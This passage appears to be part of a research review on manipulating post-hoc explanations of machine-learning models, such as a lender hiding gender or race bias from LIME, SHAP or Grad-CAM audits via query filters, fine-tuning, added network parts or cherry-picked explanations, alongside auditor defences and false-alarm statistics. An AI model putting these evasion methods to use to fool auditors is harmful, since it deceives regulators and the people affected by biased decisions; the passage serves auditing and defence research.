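Communities and Crime has about 100 features, so chance would put race in second or third place about 2% of the time. LIME's explanations stay at that level, so the disguise was complete. SHAP's explanations put race in the top three in 38% to 54% of cases, and an auditor who read a few dozen would have good reason to ask why. The COMPAS figures are weaker evidence because that dataset has only seven features. Some results also differ between the repeat and the original. For example, race came first in 29% of SHAP explanations for Communities and Crime with two harmless features in 2020, but in only 1% in the repeat.

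### What the filter's mistakes cost

The lender's actual policy changes whenever the filter mistakes a real applicant for an artificial one, because the lender then uses the harmless model for that application. If the filter instead mistakes an altered copy for a real applicant, the explainer receives the biased model's output, and the bias starts to show in the explanation.

LIME's copies are so unrealistic that the filter rarely misclassified them as real cases. With filters built for LIME, the disguised models in the 2020 experiments made the same decision as the biased rule on 100% of real cases. With filters built for SHAP, agreement was 91% for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the models in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) and found similar agreement for COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German Credit (83%),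 but 97% to 99% for Communities and Crime. Hiding the bias from SHAP therefore changed 1% to 25% of decisions on real cases, and the result for Communities and Crime depended heavily on the implementation.

For a lender, these figures probably overstate how many decisions would change. The harmless rule for Communities and Crime was effectively a coin toss, which matches any yes-or-no rule about half the time, so changing 25% of decisions means that the filter misclassified roughly half of the real communities. A lender would use a sensible model as its harmless one. The toy lender's rule without the gender term gives a different decision from the biased rule for only ten applicants in 100, all of them women. If the filter misclassified a fifth of real applicants at random, about two decisions in 100 would change, both from rejecting a woman to approving her. Seven of those ten women repaid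 in the earlier example, so the lender might not lose money.

Slack and colleagues also used COMPAS to test how good the filter has to be. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are artificial with the share of artificial inputs that are flagged. A perfect filter scores 1. LIME was very easy to mislead once the score passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations changed gradually from about 0.45, but hiding race completely took a very accurate filter. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *SHLIME* and found thresholds of about 0.75 for LIME and 0.5 for SHAP. All these thresholds are only a rough guide, because an F1 score also depends on the mix of real and artificial inputs in the test.

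The lender has to anticipate the auditor's method, though not its exact settings. A filter built for LIME did not work against SHAP, and filters built for SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees. But changing how LIME weights its copies did not weaken the disguise, and neither did using 5 or 15 typical cases instead of 10 as SHAP's source of replacement values. Using zeros as replacement values made the disguise stronger.

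Retraining the model can mislead SHAP without a filter. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (*Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, 2020) trained a network to predict income from census records, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but SHAP's overall attribution for sex fell to zero. As with substitute models, other fields can replace the one that the model no longer uses. This method leaves no second model for a whistleblower to find.

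### Looking for the change in behaviour

A disguised model treats realistic inputs one way and altered copies of them another way. Carmichael and Scheirer designed a test for this change that needs only the model's answers. The auditor collects a sample of realistic cases and queries the model on them. For every further query, the auditor finds the nearest realistic cases and calculates

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

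Here *d*_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer, and *d*_other is the typical distance to neighbours with a different one. Distances of 1 and 3 give a score of 0.75, which means the answer fits those nearby, while distances of 3 and 1 give 0.25. If no neighbour has the same answer, the score is zero. The test statistic is in effect the average score of new realistic cases minus the average score of the explainer's copies. A large difference suggests that the model switches behaviour on the copies.

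| Data | LIME, undisguised | LIME, disguised | SHAP, undisguised | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates all the disguised models from the undisguised ones. With LIME, only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 does, because LIME's copies are so far from real cases that even an undisguised model's outputs for them look unusual compared with the outputs for their neighbours. LIME therefore takes less effort to mislead than SHAP, and the deception is harder to detect.

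Carmichael and Scheirer report no false alarms, but they tested only three undisguised models, each a rule based on a single feature. Frye and colleagues point out that neural networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, without anyone intending it. An undisguised but complicated model might therefore score as high as a disguised simple one. Subtler manipulation would also be harder to detect. The biased and harmless rules in these experiments disagreed on a large share of cases, whereas the toy lender's two rules disagree on 10% of them. When the harmless model resembles the biased one, the filter's mistakes do less harm and the auditor is less likely to notice the switch.

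The test takes little effort. Its results for COMPAS became stable with about 1,000 altered copies, and the scoring worked almost as well with 10% of the data. An auditor can also use the scores to repair an explanation, by discarding queries whose answers look abnormal and generating new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well LIME's ranking for COMPAS matched the features the model used. The match fell from 0.31 to between 0.10 and 0.23 when they disguised the model, and the repair brought it back to 0.30 or 0.31.

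Changing only the gender on a real application can also reveal bias hidden by a filter, because the copy usually still looks real and goes to the biased model. In the German Credit experiment, the decision would change for every applicant whose two versions both passed as real, because the biased rule used only gender. The check is weaker if other fields, such as a title or a period of maternity leave, contradict the new gender and make the copy look artificial.

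### Explaining with realistic inputs

If an explainer's inputs look like real applications, the filter can't tell them apart. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) modified LIME and SHAP to draw their inputs from generators that learn which values occur together. For example, when SHAP keeps a large house's size fixed, the generator mostly supplies the prices of large houses. The researchers also let the manipulator use the same generators to build the filter, which makes the test stricter.

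Two of their three generators made LIME considerably harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit. The third, based on a neural network, made LIME easier to deceive, and they attribute this to poorly chosen settings. A generator built from decision trees improved SHAP the most, but SHAP still improved less than LIME because it combines generated values with the applicant's own. IME, an older method that also calculates Shapley values but substitutes values from existing cases, was fairly robust even without a generator.

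On the Communities and Crime dataset, none of the generators protected LIME. Many of the dataset's features are shares that must add up to 100%, such as the white and Asian shares of the population. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe that the generators missed these exact relationships while the manipulator's filter learned them. Loan applications contain similar relationships, since the amount borrowed, the interest rate and the term together determine the monthly payment. A filter could easily spot a generated application whose payment is slightly off.

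A more cautious manipulator could use the biased model only when the filter is very confident that an input is real. This hid the bias better, but on COMPAS the improved explainers still exposed it often enough to alert a regulator. Another drawback for the manipulator is that the harmless model then decides more of the real cases.

Realistic inputs can also improve explanations of models that nobody has manipulated. Frye and colleagues trained models to spot artificial outliers in which five of 20 features broke the usual pattern. When the data had very little noise, ordinary SHAP failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases. At the highest noise level, it failed in two thirds. Shapley values based on realistic inputs failed far less often. Baniecki and Biecek list other versions of this remedy. One draws SHAP's replacement values from cases near the applicant, and another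 uses "knockoffs", artificial features that imitate the correlations between the real ones.

### Combining methods and using old decisions

SHLIME keeps the unrealistic inputs and multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Chauhan and colleagues hoped to combine LIME's resistance to poor filters with SHAP's more gradual failure against good ones. On COMPAS, the combined explanation remained more than 80% accurate until the filter's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. LIME alone also remained accurate until about 0.75, so the improvement is mainly the slower decline. A more serious limitation is that Chauhan and colleagues used filters built for either LIME or SHAP, but none built for both. A filter made for one method often fails against the other, which may explain much of the apparent protection. They acknowledge that the comparison is not yet fair.

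Rule of Thumb explains a model using only decisions it has already made, so it sends no test queries that could trigger the filter. Rawal and colleagues fit a simple additive formula to predict those decisions, repeatedly hiding random sets of features during the fitting. A feature counts as important for an applicant if knowing its value greatly changes the predicted decision.

Researchers tested the method on ten disguised models. It ranked the sensitive feature first in 100% of cases in the six tests on COMPAS and German Credit, and in 89.5% to 91% of cases in the four on Communities and Crime. LIME and SHAP ranked that feature first in at most 4% of cases in nine of the ten tests, and in 35% of cases in the remaining test. Fitting the method's formula took about a second on a laptop. But the tests were easy, because the real decisions depended on one feature that was also the best predictor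 of them. The method also relies on genuine records, which the company usually supplies.

### When correlated features share the credit

Rule of Thumb measures which features predict a decision, but a feature can predict a decision without affecting it. Shapley values based on realistic inputs have the same weakness. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, 80% of the women and 20% of the men work part-time, and the lender subtracts 4 points for being a woman. The average effect on the score is −2 across all applicants, −4 for those known to be women, and −3.2 for those known only to work part-time, because 80% of part-time applicants are women.

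For a woman who works part-time, revealing her gender lowers the expected score by 2 points if her part-time job is not yet known, and by 0.8 if it is. Gender's attribution is the average of the two, −1.4, and part-time work gets the remaining −0.6. The table compares this lender with one that penalises part-time work and ignores gender.

| Lender's rule | Method | Gender | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
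| −4 for women | Ordinary SHAP | −2 | 0 |
| −4 for women | Realistic inputs only | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| −4 for part-time work | Ordinary SHAP | 0 | −2 |
| −4 for part-time work | Realistic inputs only | −0.6 | −1.4 |

If all of the women and none of the men worked part-time, the realistic method would give both lenders the same explanation, with −1 for each feature. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call such explanations misleading because they credit features that the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues regard the same property as an advantage. Two models that treat every real person identically get identical explanations, so a lender can't remove gender from the explanation by reconstructing it from other fields. An auditor looking for that kind of reconstruction would do better with realistic inputs. But the lender in the last row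 could fairly object to an attribution of −0.6 in a case about whether it used gender.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It changes features independently, as ordinary SHAP does, but ignores any combination outside the realistic region. All four combinations of gender and working hours occur in the example, so ManifoldShap would match ordinary SHAP and credit only the feature in the lender's rule. The two features would share credit again only if some combinations never occurred.

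Explanations that use only realistic inputs are also less secure in practice than in theory. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a biased network, fine-tuned to hide its use of sex, that made the same prediction as the original on over 99% of test cases. Even so, Shapley values calculated from estimates of the realistic distribution credited sex with less than half as much as before. Rare inputs can change these Shapley values a good deal while barely affecting the share of matching predictions. The same paper proposes weighting the model's output by how common each input is, which resisted the manipulation. Taufiq and colleagues object that this method explains the weighted output rather than the model, and they construct a case in which it gives no credit to the only feature the model uses.

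For all these remedies that generate or select inputs, the auditor must know which inputs are realistic. Frye and colleagues note that the necessary distributions can't be read directly from data with many features or continuous values, so the auditor must train another model to estimate them. ManifoldShap needs a classifier that separates realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, as does the manipulator. The lender can train its classifier on years of applications, while a regulator may have only a small sample. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore want the law to require companies to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

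## The work, data and secrecy that manipulation requires

A lender with years of loan applications already has the data to train a filter. It still needs someone who can build the filter, control of the system that answers queries, and colleagues who will keep quiet. Computing time is only part of the effort. The lender may also have to repeat the work each time it updates the model.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that the organisation giving an explanation may not own the model and may have no authority to change it. A lender that buys credit scores from a vendor would need the vendor's help to change the model. A contractor that trains a lender's model could manipulate it without the lender's staff knowing.

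### Adding parts to a network

The earlier Grad-CAM example combined two feature maps and gave a heatmap value of 4. Suppose someone adds a third map that is 100 in one corner of every image and 0 elsewhere, and gives it a weight of 100. The heatmap value in that corner rises by 10,000, so nothing else in the heatmap is visible. The new map also raises the class score by the same amount for every image, so subtracting that amount restores the original score.

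Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, manipulated the explanations of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, by adding one feature map to the 512 in its last convolutional layer. They set the new weights by hand, so the manipulation needed no training. Accuracy went from 71.592% to 71.594%, a difference of one photograph in 50,000, which they traced to rounding.

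A heatmap that never changes is easy to notice, so they also built two versions that look more natural. One shows a different meaningless pattern for each image, and the other shows the correct heatmap unless the image contains a smiley sticker. Both need a small extra network to produce the pattern and a connection from it to the class scores. The connection changes a score by at most 0.01 but has a slope of 100, much like the sine wave added to the toy lender's score.

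More convincing heatmaps therefore leave more evidence of tampering in the code. Viering and colleagues call this a weakness of their method, because anyone who reads the code or displays a diagram of the network may easily discover it. Even their simplest version has 513 feature maps instead of the published design's 512. An extra part doesn't prove deceit, though. A company might add one to stop rivals from working out how its model operates, as Viering and colleagues suggest.

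### Changing only the weights

The fine-tuning attack by Heo and colleagues does not change the network's architecture, so a diagram of the network would not reveal it, but the attack takes more work. They needed the ImageNet training set as well as the model's weights, and they chose settings for 24 combinations of network, false heatmap and explanation method, with the weight on the explanation penalty ranging from 0.25 to 15. To swap the explanations of two objects, they also had to make 1,100 composite training pictures. They used a consumer graphics card but do not report how long the training took.

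The extra work made the manipulation harder to detect. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50 to see whether this would reveal or undo the manipulation. As the noise increased, accuracy fell much as it did in the original network, and the false heatmaps mostly remained.

A manipulator might eventually get this concealment without the training. Viering and colleagues believe their hand-built changes could fit inside an unchanged architecture, because networks contain many redundant weights. They cite a study that removed 35% of the weights from a digit classifier with little loss of accuracy. They suggest using such spare capacity to produce the false explanation, but left this to future work.

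### Misleading several methods at once

On tabular data, a single change to a model can be enough to mislead an auditor who compares several explanation methods. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained neural networks with a penalty on how fast the prediction error changes with one sensitive feature, such as gender. The penalty is not specific to any explanation method, yet the feature became less important under all six methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

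In the income data, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,029 people before the retraining and for 29 after it. For SHAP, the number fell from 3,821 to almost none. Misleading more explanation methods did not require more work. Dimanov and colleagues used 100 training steps and the same penalty weight for all ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature.

The manipulation changed between 7% and 19% of predictions on new data, depending on the dataset and feature, and lowered average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. The toy lender's gender penalty decides only 10 cases in 100, so a manipulation that changed 7 to 19 decisions in 100 might undo much of the discrimination it was meant to hide. Dimanov and colleagues found no consistent effect on fairness, with some models becoming fairer and others less fair.

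These results also leave some doubt about how false the new explanations were. If six different methods all show less reliance on gender, the model may really rely on it less. Dimanov and colleagues reply that their models must still have used the sensitive feature, because they were more accurate than models trained with it held constant. The higher accuracy shows that the models relied on the feature to some extent, but it doesn't show that the explanations understated this reliance as badly as the rankings suggest.

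The evidence on images is mixed about whether manipulating one explanation method also affects others. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) describes changes to a network's weights as affecting every method considered. In Heo and colleagues' own figures, however, manipulating Grad-CAM usually affected the other methods' heatmaps much less. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, also found that success against one method does not generally carry over to others, and they left misleading several at once to future work.

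An auditor can use this by averaging the heatmaps from several methods. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, report that the average resists manipulation even when the attacker knows the model's weights and which methods the auditor will combine. Baniecki and Biecek list this as a defence against attacks that alter images, so it may offer less protection against attacks that retrain the model.

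### What the papers report, and what they leave out

The table compares the main manipulations. A question mark shows where a measurement is missing.

| Manipulation | Access | Data | Reported work | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering images (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Model's gradients, image files | Each image and a target heatmap | 500–1,500 rounds per image on the main network | ? |
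| Adding parts (Viering and colleagues) | Weights and code | None | New weights set by hand; staff time ? | ? |
| Fine-tuning against one method (Heo and colleagues) | Weights | Training data | Settings chosen for each network and method; training time ? | ? |
| Penalising one feature (Dimanov and colleagues) | Weights | Training data | 100 steps; staff time ? | ? |
| Filtering queries (Slack and colleagues) | System that answers queries | Real records and altered copies | A filter and a second model; staff time ? | ? |
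| Offering a substitute (Aïvodji and colleagues) | Model's answers | Complainants' applications | A search yielding up to 600 rule lists; staff time ? | An old substitute often still fits |

The table's most important omission is staff time, which costs far more than a few hours on a graphics card. Researchers who publish an attack also leave out their failed attempts, while later users can start from the published code. The table therefore can't show whether a competent engineer would need an afternoon or three months.

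Upkeep probably differs more between methods than the initial work does. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve falsified gradients, so a lender that retrains its model every month on new loans would have to falsify them again each time and check that the manipulation still worked. A filter should last longer, since it detects unrealistic applications whatever the biased model does with real ones. The type of model also limits the lender's options. Most attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's survey assume a neural network, so a lender that uses decision trees would have to rely on a filter, a substitute or a false report.

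### Insiders and records

Each person who knows about a manipulation may reveal it. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret comes out within three years is then 37% (1 − 0.95⁹) if three people know and 79% if ten do. The 5% is invented, and colleagues do not act independently, because one resignation or lawsuit can lead several to talk. But the calculation shows why a scheme that a single analyst can carry out is much less likely to be exposed than one that needs engineers, a data team and a compliance officer.

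Some manipulations also leave records that are hard to explain. Dimanov and colleagues' procedure requires the user to specify the feature that should appear less important. A bank that used it to hide the role of gender would have a training script that singles out gender and penalises the model for showing any sensitivity to it. The finished weights would not reveal the penalty, but the script might survive in backups, in version history or on a former employee's laptop. The bank could claim that it was trying to make the model fairer, but this would be believable only if it had also checked whether women's approval rates improved.

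A filter is harder to excuse, because the system must contain a second model and a rule for when to use it. Whether the filter stays secret depends partly on what the auditor can demand to see. An auditor who can read the code could find it in an hour, whereas an outsider who can only send queries needs a statistical test.

### The auditor's bill

An auditor can defeat a manipulation with much less work than it took to build. For example, changing the gender on 1,000 applications and comparing the decisions takes 2,000 queries, and running a second explanation method needs no training. An auditor with access to the code can also compare a network's layers with the published design.

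The work required grows quickly when access is poor. In experiments by Merrer and Trédan, which Baniecki and Biecek describe, customers would have needed an impractically large number of queries to discover that a company was explaining a fair-looking substitute for its real model. Projecting explanations onto the data manifold can add days of computing.

The auditor must also examine honest companies. Suppose one lender in 100 manipulates its explanations, the manipulation takes four weeks of work, and a thorough audit takes one week. An auditor that thoroughly audits every lender spends 100 weeks for each manipulator, 25 times as long as the manipulator spent. Quick checks on every lender, with thorough audits only where something looks wrong, would narrow this gap.

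### Choosing the most flattering honest explanation

A lender can often get the explanation it wants more easily, and then the effort of manipulation is no deterrent. Honest methods often disagree, so the lender can report whichever one gives gender the least weight. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) notes this disagreement for image classifiers.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant in an Australian credit dataset whom a model had refused. They ran ten algorithms that look for changes to the application that would reverse the decision, and nine succeeded. One of the nine changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only the applicant's other investments. Only one changed the applicant's sex, and it changed all 14 fields. A lender that wanted to keep sex out of the explanation could have chosen any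 of the other eight explanations.

The lender doesn't have to change methods. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies it makes and how it weights them, and they can vary between runs because the copies are random. If gender drops out of the reported reasons in one run out of 20, a lender that runs LIME 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one such result. Hiding gender is easier still with DiCE, one of the ten algorithms, which lets the user list the features it may change. If gender isn't on the list, no explanation will mention it.

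Goethals and colleagues describe the selected explanations as technically correct, so selecting them leaves no trace in the model's weights, the data or the decisions. An auditor who repeats the reported method with the same settings and random seed gets the same result. The evidence is in the explanations that the lender did not report, which a single analyst can delete.

Even when records survive, the choices they document may look legitimate. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers used arbitrary rules, such as personal preference, to choose between conflicting explanations. Leaving gender off the list of features DiCE can change may also be legitimate, since applicants want advice they can act on. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* found that an outside auditor struggles to detect selection even in a deliberately simple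 setting where the provider hides explanations that involve sensitive attributes.

Manipulating explanations can considerably increase users' trust in a model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how misleading explanations affect that trust. Baniecki and Biecek report that participants in the user study trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender, and more when it mentioned features relevant to the task.

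This route works only where a reasonable-looking choice gives the desired answer. To remove gender from an Integrated Gradients explanation, for instance, the toy lender has to choose a woman as the reference, and an auditor may ask why. Goethals and colleagues add that switching methods from one applicant to the next may attract attention, because the explanations can have visibly different formats.

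### Naming the method in advance

As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require full disclosure of the explanation method and its settings. Disclosure lets an auditor reproduce the result, but a lender can truthfully disclose the one method it chose after trying ten. A stricter rule would make the lender name the method before it sees any explanations of the model. The lender would also have to specify in advance the software version, the reference input, the features that may appear, and how to choose between several valid explanations. Without an agreed criterion for that choice, an auditor could not say which explanation the lender should have reported.

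The lender might still experiment privately and then commit to the method and seed that give the most flattering result. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the method, or by choosing the random seed after the lender has submitted its model. In the LIME example, a seed chosen by the regulator would cut the lender's chance of a flattering result from 92% to 5%. Goethals and colleagues favour agreed methods for each kind of use, with independent auditors, but they doubt any one method will be best everywhere.

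If the regulator announces the method early, a manipulator also learns which one to target. A lender that can no longer choose between Grad-CAM and LRP could fine-tune its model against whichever the regulator has named. Fine-tuning would require engineering work and usually reduce the model's accuracy. It would also create scripts and witnesses, which selective reporting avoids. The regulator could make this manipulation even harder by keeping a second method undisclosed.

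## Statistical tests for a manipulated explanation

An auditor who finds no scripts or witnesses can still look for signs of manipulation in the model and its explanations. A sign is useful only if unmanipulated models rarely show it. For example, flagging every lender whose explanations leave out gender would catch every lender that has hidden its use of gender, but also every lender that doesn't use it. Few of the studies below measured how often their tests raise such false alarms.

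### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

If a heatmap is accurate, blanking out the pixels it ranks highest should quickly lower the model's confidence. To check this, the auditor needs the heatmap and the model's probabilities, but not its weights. A common score is the average fall from the starting probability, measured after each block of pixels is blanked out. Suppose the probability starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 as the auditor blanks out three blocks. The falls are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, so the score is 0.57. Blanking out blocks in random order might give probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, for a score of 0.20.

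Heo and colleagues ran the pixel-removal test on 10,000 images with a DenseNet121 they had trained to give low Grad-CAM scores to the pixels that originally ranked highest. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated heatmaps affected the predictions less than removing them at random. Removing them in the order given by the original heatmaps had almost the same effect on the manipulated network as on the original one, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new heatmaps were wrong. An auditor rarely has the original heatmaps, but doesn't need them to compare the reported ones with a random order.

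This manipulation was easy to expose because it pushed down the pixels that mattered most. A subtler one could go undetected. For example, if a model for reading chest scans relies on both the lungs and a hospital label in the corner, a false heatmap that drops the label but keeps the lungs would still do much better than a random one.

Unmanipulated heatmaps can also fail these tests. Bhalla and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues, who retrained models after removing the highlighted pixels and found most gradient-based explanations no better than random. Blanking out pixels also produces images unlike any the model has seen. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a camel photograph, where painting the sky a uniform colour may drastically change the prediction even if the sky played no part in the original one. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) adds that such measures are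 sensitive to invisible changes in the image and to arbitrary design choices. Heo and colleagues tested only one manipulated network, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from their result.

### Testing explanations without altering the data

On tabular data, tests that alter the inputs can fail altogether. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models that use the filter described earlier to decide real cases by race or gender and artificial ones by a harmless feature. One test altered the feature that an explanation ranked highest and measured whether the model's output changed a lot. A second altered the features ranked lowest and measured whether the output changed only a little. Both should have scored an explanation that named race or gender above one that named a harmless feature. The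 first test failed for three models and the second for seven, an overall error rate of 50%.

These failures occur because changing a feature can make a real case look artificial, and the filter then sends it to the harmless model. For one COMPAS model, altering race changed the output by 0.006 on average, while altering an invented, harmless feature changed it by 0.035.

Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, uses unaltered cases. For each case, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases with the most similar values for those features, and predicts the model's decision from its decisions on those cases. The score is the share of correct predictions. Explanations that named the sensitive feature scored between 0.955 and 1, and those that named a harmless one scored between 0.68 and 0.765. AXE ranked the correct explanation first for all ten models. It needs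 only a set of real cases, the model's decisions on them and the explanations.

This 100% success rate is weak evidence of how well AXE would do in an audit. Rawal and colleagues built the competing explanations by hand, so the correct one was always among those compared. They report no false-alarm rate for honest models. Each of their models also relied on a single feature, so a false explanation predicted poorly. The toy lender would be much harder to catch. Without the gender term, its rule still gives the right decision for 90 of 100 applicants, so an explanation that named only income and debt could score about 0.90 while hiding the discrimination. An honest explanation might score no higher, because an applicant's nearest neighbours are never exactly like the applicant.

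### Adding noise to the weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can add random noise to them instead of disturbing the data. The idea comes from research on attacks on predictions, where a little random noise can expose an image altered to fool a classifier. Adding noise to the weights of the ResNet50 that Heo and colleagues had manipulated did not reveal the manipulation, and most of the false heatmaps remained. This evidence again comes from one network, and a hand-built manipulation might respond differently because it depends on a few precisely chosen weights instead of small changes to many.

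Researchers have put less effort into exposing fine-tuned models than into defeating the filter by Slack and colleagues. In their 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek list 21 defences and link each to at most two attacks. Five respond to the filter, and only one responds to the fine-tuning by Heo and colleagues.

### Comparing explanation methods

Manipulating one explanation method often leaves others intact, so disagreement between methods could be a warning sign, but methods also disagree about models that haven't been manipulated. An auditor can run LIME and SHAP with black-box access but needs the model's weights to run gradient methods.

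Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on unmanipulated models. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so their pixel rankings were practically unrelated. LIME and SHAP, which ranked larger patches of the image, had a correlation of 0.90.

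In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used both LIME and SHAP to explain a credit model trained on 26,064 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but their rank correlation was 0.43. On the paper's measure, that means they put about 29% of feature pairs in opposite orders. An auditor who expected LIME and SHAP to rank the features in the same order would have flagged this model.

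The auditor could restrict the test to methods that usually agree, but these may also fail together. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with Integrated Gradients. In the manipulated text classifiers described earlier, the false gradient usually distorted SmoothGrad as well, but mostly failed to distort Integrated Gradients. If the same pattern holds across both kinds of data, comparing the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients would reveal the manipulation, but those two methods disagree even when a model has not been manipulated.

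A more promising test compares two explanations from the same method, changing only the inputs the method uses. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Shrotri and colleagues, who restricted LIME's altered copies of an input to combinations of feature values that a user considers possible. A large difference between the ordinary and restricted explanations can reveal a model that treats impossible inputs differently. Carmichael and Scheirer's test on artificial inputs checks for much the same behavior.

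### Comparing the model with an honest copy

An auditor who has the training data can train a new model and compare its explanations with those of the company's model. The comparison is informative only if models trained without manipulation give similar explanations. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* measured this similarity for models that predict how goods travel, by retraining each type of model with 20 random seeds.

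The *Reliability Study* (2026) compared SHAP's top five features in each pair of runs, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.80 for boosted decision trees, or between four and five shared features, and 0.38 for a basic neural network, or fewer than three. Between different types of model the average was 0.44, and some pairs shared only one feature. If gender is missing from a neural network's top five but appears in the top five for the auditor's copy, the random seed may explain the difference.

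Closely related features are even less stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Pairs of features with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 swapped places in 36% to 48% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A lender's records might contain such a pair if they include both gender and a title such as "Mr" or "Ms". The auditor could avoid some false alarms by adding up the attributions of related features before comparing models. The auditor would also learn more from 20 honest copies than from one.

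### A test with a known false-alarm rate

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, measured how often their test flags honest companies. In their scenario, a model favours men and the auditor uses SHAP to find out whether it relies on gender directly. The company won't hand over its full records. It first gives the auditor the model's output for every person in both groups, then supplies a sample of women and a sample of men, which it is supposed to choose at random.

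The auditor can therefore check whether the outputs in each sample look like a random draw from its group. Laberge and colleagues applied two standard statistical tests to each group and set the thresholds so that the four tests together should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. When they drew honest samples 1,000 times for each of several models and datasets, the false-alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0%.

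The test systematically caught an earlier manipulation, which altered people's records without keeping the overall distribution realistic. It consistently missed a manipulation that Laberge and colleagues designed to evade it. Their method used only real records, chosen so that their outputs still looked random, and typically reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on two datasets and 50% on two others. In one example from the census data, gender went from having the most negative attribution to ranking sixth.

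In this scenario, the auditor could check only the outputs, but the manipulator could also see each person's other features. The manipulation works because the effect of gender can differ between people with similar outputs. It would fail with the toy lender's model, which subtracts exactly 4 points for every woman, whoever is in the sample.

### What a flag is worth

The earlier example in which most flags were false alarms assumed that 1% of explanations are manipulated. Suppose instead that 5% of models are, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of honest models. Of 1,000 models, 50 are manipulated and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. The share of flagged models that are manipulated is

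$$\frac{0.05\times 0.90}{0.05\times 0.90+0.95\times 0.10}=\frac{45}{140}\approx 32\%$$

About two in three flagged companies have done nothing wrong. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate and how common manipulation is, for a test that catches 90% of manipulated models.

| Share of models manipulated | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
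| 1% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 82% | 96% |

Nobody knows which row applies to lenders, and the published studies rarely show which column applies to a test. Carmichael and Scheirer tested three undisguised models, which is far too few, since a test that flags 63% of honest models would still pass all three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, a researcher would need to test 29 honest models without a false alarm. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299. Those models would also have to resemble the ones that companies use.

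A flag can still save an auditor a lot of work. In the 5% example, inspecting only the 140 flagged models finds 45 of the 50 manipulated ones, or about one for every three inspections, compared with one for every 20 if the auditor inspected all 1,000. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, such as asking for the weights, training scripts and earlier versions of the model, or changing the gender on real applications and comparing the decisions.

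A flag doesn't justify a finding of fraud, because the probability of manipulation is still only 32%. A statistical test also can't show intent, since a badly chosen reference can produce the same explanation as one chosen to deceive. Passing the test doesn't clear a model either, because five of the 50 manipulated models pass.

A second test can strengthen the evidence that a flagged model is manipulated. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, about 41 manipulated and 10 honest models fail both, so 81% of the models that fail both are manipulated. Real tests are unlikely to be this independent, because a complicated honest model that behaves erratically on altered inputs could fail both a removal test and a comparison of LIME with SHAP for that reason.

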